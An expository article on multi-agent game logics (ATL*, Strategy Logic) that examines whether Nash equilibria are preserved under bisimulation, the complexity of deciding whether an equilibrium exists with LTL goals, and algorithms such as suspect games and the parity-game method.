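For three or more players, the entry "SL" fits the later counterexample, which shows that no ATL* formula could replace it. The entry is less obvious for two players, where bisimilarity preserves the existence of equilibria. But ATL* can also fail to distinguish structures that are not bisimilar, because it expresses only what coalitions can guarantee. Consider a one-round game in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column, with goals F p for player 1 and F q for player 2.

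| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | neither | neither |
| Row 2 | p | q |
| Row 3 | q | p |
| Row 4 | neither | neither |

The game has no equilibrium. When neither p nor q results, player 1 can win by moving to row 2 or row 3. When p or q results, the loser can win by switching between these rows (player 1) or between the columns (player 2). Changing the result of row 4 and left to p creates an equilibrium, because player 1 wins there and player 2 would still lose after switching columns.

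Yet the change does not affect the truth of any ATL* formula. By choosing row 4, player 1 can now guarantee only that q will not occur, and row 1 already guarantees that neither p nor q will. The other coalitions can guarantee exactly what they could before. The two versions are not bisimilar, since the same action profile leads to different labels. So even for two players, ATL* needs action labels to recognise an equilibrium in a given game.

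Gutierrez and Wooldridge, with new co-authors, later described the limits of ATL* more bluntly in *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023). They remark that the logic "famously cannot represent" Nash equilibrium and that representing it takes explicit quantification over strategies. The remark is correct if "represent" means expressing the property in arbitrary games with simultaneous moves, but it does not hold for sequential games. It also does not contradict the 2015 result on NE satisfiability, which only needs a formula that is satisfiable in the right cases.

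### What should give way?

Bisimilarity, run-based strategies and Nash equilibrium are standard notions, but they do not fit together. Gutierrez and colleagues say they have no definite answer on whether bisimilarity or Nash equilibrium is the wrong notion for such games. They suspect the problem is instead the model of strategies, partly because strong and subgame-perfect equilibria fail in the same way.

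Belardinelli and colleagues define new notions of bisimulation for several fragments of SL and prove that bisimilar structures satisfy the same formulas of the corresponding fragment. For the simpler fragments, the converse also holds, so structures that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar. The converse fails for the more expressive fragments, including one that can describe Nash equilibria. A relation that preserves equilibria must also distinguish the split game from the merged one, so a tool that relies on it can shrink structures less often.

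They also observed that the 2017 paper had not considered variants such as alternating bisimulation, which ignores the names of actions and compares what coalitions can bring about. In response, the 2018 version states that the three-player counterexample also works for this relation. A looser relation could hardly have avoided the counterexample, since it treats even more games as equivalent.

One can also replace Nash equilibrium. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* studies the core, the set of strategy profiles from which no group of losing players can deviate in a way that guarantees all their goals, whatever the rest do. ATL* can express that some profile in the core has a given set W of winners:

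E NEGoal(W) ∧ ⋀L ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩ ⋀j∈L γj,

where L ranges over the non-empty groups of players outside W, and NEGoal(W) again means that exactly the players in W reach their goals. The core is therefore insensitive to the difference between bisimilar structures, and Gutierrez and colleagues prove that it is never empty.

The core is a different kind of stability from Nash equilibrium. If two players control p and q respectively, and both need p and q to hold forever, then keeping both propositions false is a Nash equilibrium. The core excludes this profile because the players could succeed together. In both of the three-player games, however, every profile belongs to the core, because no player can guarantee its goal alone and no two of the goals are compatible. A stricter version, the strong core, ignores threats that would make a current winner lose. The only characterisation the same authors found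 for it is in SL, and they believe that it is not invariant under bisimilarity.

Changing the model of strategies lets us keep both Nash equilibrium and ordinary bisimilarity. The team behind the counterexample chose computation-based strategies for their own software, EVE. Run-based strategies are still the usual choice, and *Cooperative Concurrent Games* uses them for consistency with the literature while acknowledging the advantages of computation-based ones. Choosing computation-based strategies also involves an assumption about what the system's components can observe. If player 3 stands for a component that receives every message the others send, run-based strategies in the merged game understate what it can do. But if the component can observe only the state, computation-based strategies overstate its abilities, and a tool that uses them will report an equilibrium that the components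 cannot carry out.

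## How hard is it to decide whether an equilibrium exists?

Deciding whether a given game with LTL goals has a Nash equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that the problem is in 2EXPTIME and every other problem in that class reduces to it.

The upper bound comes from Strategy Logic (SL), although SL as a whole is much harder. Mogavero and colleagues showed that model checking a formula whose strategy quantifiers alternate k times can require k-fold exponential space, so the problem is non-elementary when k has no limit. The equilibrium formula alternates only once and belongs to the Boolean-goal fragment of SL, in which a formula lists its quantifiers first and then combines goals using "and", "or" and "not". A goal assigns a strategy to every player and states a temporal property of the resulting run. Mogavero and colleagues could only place model checking for the whole fragment between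 2EXPTIME and non-elementary. But Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015) report in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* that it is 2EXPTIME-complete for formulas with one alternation.

Pshenitsyn (2026), in *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic*, proved that satisfiability is exactly as hard as deciding which statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers are true. This holds even for Boolean-goal formulas whose only temporal operator is X. In the proof, the states that play can reach in one step stand for numbers, and a strategy encodes a set of numbers by what it does at each of these states. Mogavero and colleagues had published a weaker lower bound in 2017. Catta, Galimullin and Murano found a gap in its proof in 2025, but the rest of the proof still shows that the problem is undecidable.

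The undecidability of SL satisfiability does not make NE satisfiability undecidable, because NE satisfiability fixes the players' actions from the start. Pshenitsyn's encoding needs infinitely many actions, and SL satisfiability becomes decidable when the number of actions is bounded in advance.

### Where the difficulty comes from

The lower bound comes from LTL synthesis, the problem of deciding whether a system can choose its outputs so that a formula φ holds whatever inputs its environment chooses. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

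Adding a coin game turns the question of whether the system can enforce φ into a question about equilibria. The system is player 1 and the environment is player 2, and in the first round both also simultaneously show one side of a coin. Player 1's goal is that φ holds or the coins match, and player 2's goal is the opposite. Since the goals are opposed, an equilibrium exists if and only if one of the players has a winning strategy. Player 2 never has one, because player 1 could show the same side of the coin as player 2. Player 1 has one exactly when it can enforce φ, because otherwise, against any strategy of player 1, player 2 can make φ false and show the other side of the coin. So the game has an equilibrium if and only if the system can enforce φ.

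The coins have to be shown simultaneously for there to be no equilibrium. In a sequential game between two players with opposite LTL goals, one player always has a winning strategy, so an equilibrium exists.

With simpler goals, the problem is much easier. Bouyer and colleagues determined its complexity for games whose transition function is written out as a table:

| Each player's goal | Deciding whether an equilibrium exists |
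|---|---|
| reach a target state (reachability) | NP-complete |
| avoid certain states (safety) | NP-complete |
| visit target states infinitely often (Büchi) | P-complete |
| visit certain states only finitely often (co-Büchi) | NP-complete |

The doubly exponential running time is therefore due to LTL. To track whether a run is on course to satisfy an LTL goal, an algorithm uses a deterministic automaton, whose number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

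### The size of the equilibrium formula

When only the goals and actions are given, Gutierrez and colleagues derive their upper bound from φNE, the equilibrium formula for simultaneous moves. Satisfiability for mATL* is in 2EXPTIME, so one can test φNE directly, without the computationally demanding translation into ATL*. But this bound depends on the length of φNE, which can be much longer than the input.

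With three players who have 2, 2 and 4 actions, as in the merged and split games, there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of winners and 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 action profiles. For each profile and each player, φNE contains a condition that the others can punish that player for deviating from the profile, which makes 16 × 3 = 48 conditions. Written out in full, the formula repeats each condition for all four sets of winners that exclude the player, which makes 192. Gutierrez and colleagues measure length by the number of different subformulas, so they would count only the 48.

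With ten players who have two actions each, the input lists 20 actions, but there are 1,024 action profiles and 10,240 different conditions. The formula therefore grows exponentially with the number of players, and a doubly exponential procedure applied to it takes triply exponential time. The argument gives a 2EXPTIME bound only if the number of players is fixed or every action profile counts as part of the input.

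The growth that comes from listing the sets of winners is easy to avoid. The formula can instead require, for each player, that the player's goal holds or that the others can punish the player after every deviation. The action profiles are harder to remove, because the formula must compare what each player did with what that player was supposed to do.

### A problem whose answer is always yes

Corollary 11 of the 2015 paper states that NE satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete. As defined there, an instance consists of players, actions, atomic propositions and LTL goals over these propositions, and the problem is to decide whether the players have a Nash equilibrium on some structure. But such a structure always exists, because nobody's choice affects the run on the one-state structure described earlier, so every profile is an equilibrium there.

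Requiring a deterministic past does not change this. Suppose there is one state for each action profile, all these states have the same atomic propositions, and each profile leads from every state to its own state. Then only one profile leads into each state, and one can add labels that record the actions. The goals do not mention these labels, so each goal is satisfied on all runs or on none.

An algorithm can therefore answer "yes" without reading the goals, and the problem cannot be 2EXPTIME-hard. A reduction from a hard problem would have to map its "no" instances to "no" instances of NE satisfiability, which has none. This follows directly from the definitions. Gutierrez and colleagues argue only for the upper bound, and the publisher's record of their paper shows no correction.

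One way to make the problem nontrivial again is to supply a further ATL* formula ψ and ask for a structure that satisfies ψ and has an equilibrium. If the players have enough actions, this is at least as hard as satisfiability for ATL*, which is 2EXPTIME-complete, because when all the goals are trivially true, every profile is an equilibrium and the only question left is whether ψ is satisfiable. For the upper bound, one can test whether φNE ∧ ψ is satisfiable, but only over structures whose labels record the actions correctly.

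The other way is to let the goals refer to propositions that the players control, as in iterated Boolean games. The players can then disagree about what should happen, and no choice of structure can remove their control over it. The reduction from LTL synthesis works here too, with player 1 controlling the system's outputs and its own coin, and player 2 controlling the inputs and the other coin.

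### An algorithm for two players

Gutierrez and colleagues give a separate algorithm for two players that takes this kind of input. It runs four tests and returns yes if any succeeds. In matching pennies, player 1 controls p and player 2 controls q. Player 1 wants p ↔ q to hold in the first round, and player 2 wants it to fail.

| Test | Result for matching pennies |
|---|---|
| Can both goals hold on the same run? | No, they contradict each other. |
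| Can either player guarantee its own goal? | No, the other player can always choose the value that defeats it. |
| Can each player prevent the other's goal? | No, preventing the other's goal would mean guaranteeing its own. |
| Can either player prevent the other's goal with a strategy that still allows its own? | No, for the same reason. |

The algorithm correctly answers that there is no equilibrium.

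The first test checks for an equilibrium in which both players win, the third for one in which both lose, and the fourth for one in which only one wins. These are the only possible kinds, so the second test is only a shortcut. If player 1 has a winning strategy, the first test succeeds when player 2 has a reply with which both win, and the fourth succeeds otherwise.

The first test requires only LTL satisfiability, while the others use synthesis for CTL*, a branching-time logic that contains LTL. Having only two players does not reduce the worst-case complexity. Gutierrez and colleagues also express the four tests in mATL*. Only the fourth needs action labels and the proposition "present", and they do not see how to avoid "present" there.

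### Deviations by groups

The 2015 paper extends its results to strong Nash equilibria, from which no group can deviate to the benefit of all its members. But its formal definition requires that, for every group C and every joint deviation, *all* members of C weakly prefer the original run, when it should require this of *at least one* member.

The accomplices game shows how the printed definition of strong equilibrium differs from the intended one. Suppose only player 1 defects in the first round, so that player 1 goes free and player 2 goes to jail. Player 2 cannot gain by deviating alone, and player 1 already has what it wants, so no group can make all its members better off. This is a strong equilibrium in the intended sense, but not under the printed definition, because player 2 would have gained if both had stayed silent forever. If instead both defect in the first round, the profile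 is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, since both would gain by staying silent forever.

The formula for strong equilibria has the intended meaning. For each group C of losers, it replaces ⟨⟨Ag−j⟩⟩¬γj with ⟨⟨Ag−C⟩⟩⋁j∈C ¬γj, so the remaining players only have to stop at least one member of C from achieving their goal. The formula has conditions for groups as well as single players, which adds another exponential factor to the count.

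For two players, a Nash equilibrium exists if and only if a strong one does. If the two can deviate from a Nash equilibrium so that both gain, the new run satisfies both goals and is a strong equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues make a similar claim about sequential games, on the grounds that only one player can deviate at a time. But players can deviate one after another. In the earlier game, player 1 stops or continues, and player 2 then picks p or q. Stopping is an equilibrium run even if both players want p, although player 1 could continue and player 2 could pick p. The stopping run satisfies the sequential formula, but no strong equilibrium produces it. The game still has a strong equilibrium on another run, but with more than two players the claim would need a further argument.

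### Finite memory

According to Corollary 16, every equilibrium can be realised with finite-memory strategies, which a machine with finitely many internal states can carry out. Taken literally, this is false. When all players use such strategies on a finite structure, the run eventually repeats the same cycle forever. But suppose one player chooses in each round whether p is true and has a goal that is always satisfied. Making p true in exactly rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is then an equilibrium, and no finite-memory strategies produce this run.

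The corollary is better read as a claim that if any equilibrium exists, then so does one with finite-memory strategies. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, restates a more precise result by Bouyer and colleagues for games where each player's success depends only on which states a run visits and which of them it visits infinitely often. In these games, for every equilibrium run there is another equilibrium run with the same winners that consists of an initial part and a loop, each no longer than the square of the number of states. LTL goals take this form once one adds the states of their automata to the game.

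### Tracking the suspects

φNE requires structures in which every deviation reveals who caused it. Bouyer and colleagues developed a method for run-based strategies that works without this requirement. They convert the original game into a suspect game between two new players, Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that a run is an equilibrium run, and Adam tries to show that some player could profitably leave it.

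In each round, Eve proposes an action profile and Adam chooses the next state. If the profile leads to that state, nobody needs to have deviated and the set of suspects stays the same. Otherwise, the suspects who remain are those who could have caused the move by changing only their own action. Formally, player i is a suspect for a move from s to s′ under profile d if it has an action a such that δ(s, (d−i, a)) = s′. Eve wins if no player who remains a suspect forever does better than on the proposed run. A run is an equilibrium run if and only if Eve has a winning strategy that produces it whenever Adam follows her proposals.

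Suppose that in the merged game Eve proposes that all three players open with a. Adam moves to s1 instead, which leaves players 1 and 2 as suspects. Eve must then propose an action for player 3. If she proposes a or b, Adam can move to the state where p holds, and player 1 gains. If she proposes a′ or b′, he can move to the state where q holds, and player 2 gains. In the split game, if Adam moves to s1, only player 1 is a suspect, so Eve can safely propose a′. If he moves to s1′, only player 2 is a suspect, and she can safely propose b. The method therefore finds the equilibrium in the split game and correctly rejects the same opening in the merged one.

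### The parity-game method

EVE, the tool that Gutierrez and colleagues described in 2020, uses computation-based strategies, so the players always see who deviated. Its algorithm has three steps.

First, it combines the structure with a deterministic automaton for each goal. Each state of the combined game records the original state and how far every goal has progressed. Each goal becomes a parity condition, which numbers the states and is satisfied if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. No finite part of a run affects whether the run satisfies such a condition, so the punishers no longer need a separate memory of the past.

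The algorithm then goes through the possible sets of winners. For each loser j, it solves a two-player game in which the other players choose their actions first and j replies, to find the states from which the others can defeat j. It removes all other states, along with any choice of actions that would let j escape to a removed state.

Finally, the algorithm searches the remaining game for a path that satisfies all the winners' goals. If such a path exists for at least one set of winners, the game has an equilibrium.

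On the merged game, the algorithm returns yes. At s1, the other players can defeat player 1 if player 3 chooses a′, and they can defeat player 2 if player 3 chooses a. The opening in which all three choose a therefore remains after the second step, with player 3 as the only winner. That is correct for computation-based strategies, although the answer for run-based strategies should be no.

The running time is doubly exponential in the size of the goals. Checking every set of winners multiplies this by only 2ⁿ for n players, so the method stays within 2EXPTIME even when n is not fixed. The same bound holds for iterated Boolean games. Their structures have up to 2ᵐ states for m propositions, but this single exponential does not take the total beyond 2EXPTIME. The method therefore gives an upper bound for these games that cannot be derived directly from φNE because of the formula's length. However,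 with more than two players who cannot fully observe the game, the existence problem is undecidable.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Bhaduri looks for good equilibria in the same explicitly represented concurrent games that Bouyer and colleagues studied. Deciding whether some equilibrium has at least a given number of winners is no harder than deciding whether one exists with specified winners. It may be harder to decide whether there is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, one whose set of winners no run of the game can enlarge. For reachability goals, this problem is NP-hard, and the best known algorithm runs in polynomial time with access to a procedure that solves NP problems. For Büchi goals, both problems are in P.

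Equilibrium problems can be hard even with simple goals if the game is described compactly. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) considers games of bounded length with reachability goals, chosen to keep the complexity of temporal logic separate from that of equilibrium. Just checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium in these games is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes singly exponential time in the worst case.

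Restricting the players' memory can make the problem easier. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, study a version of SL with knowledge operators, where players have incomplete information and their strategies depend only on what they currently observe. If the system is given explicitly, model checking is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. This covers the equilibrium formula with LTL goals, as long as deviations are also memoryless. For succinctly described systems, He and colleagues show that the complexity rises to a class between nondeterministic exponential time and exponential space.

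Quantitative goals can leave a problem's complexity unchanged or make it undecidable. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* adds requirements on long-run average rewards to ATL* formulas in weighted concurrent games. With a single type of reward, model checking remains 2EXPTIME-complete, though this result concerns what coalitions can guarantee, not equilibria. Brice (2025) shows in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that for energy goals, where a player's running balance must never fall below zero, it is undecidable whether a game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in specified ranges.
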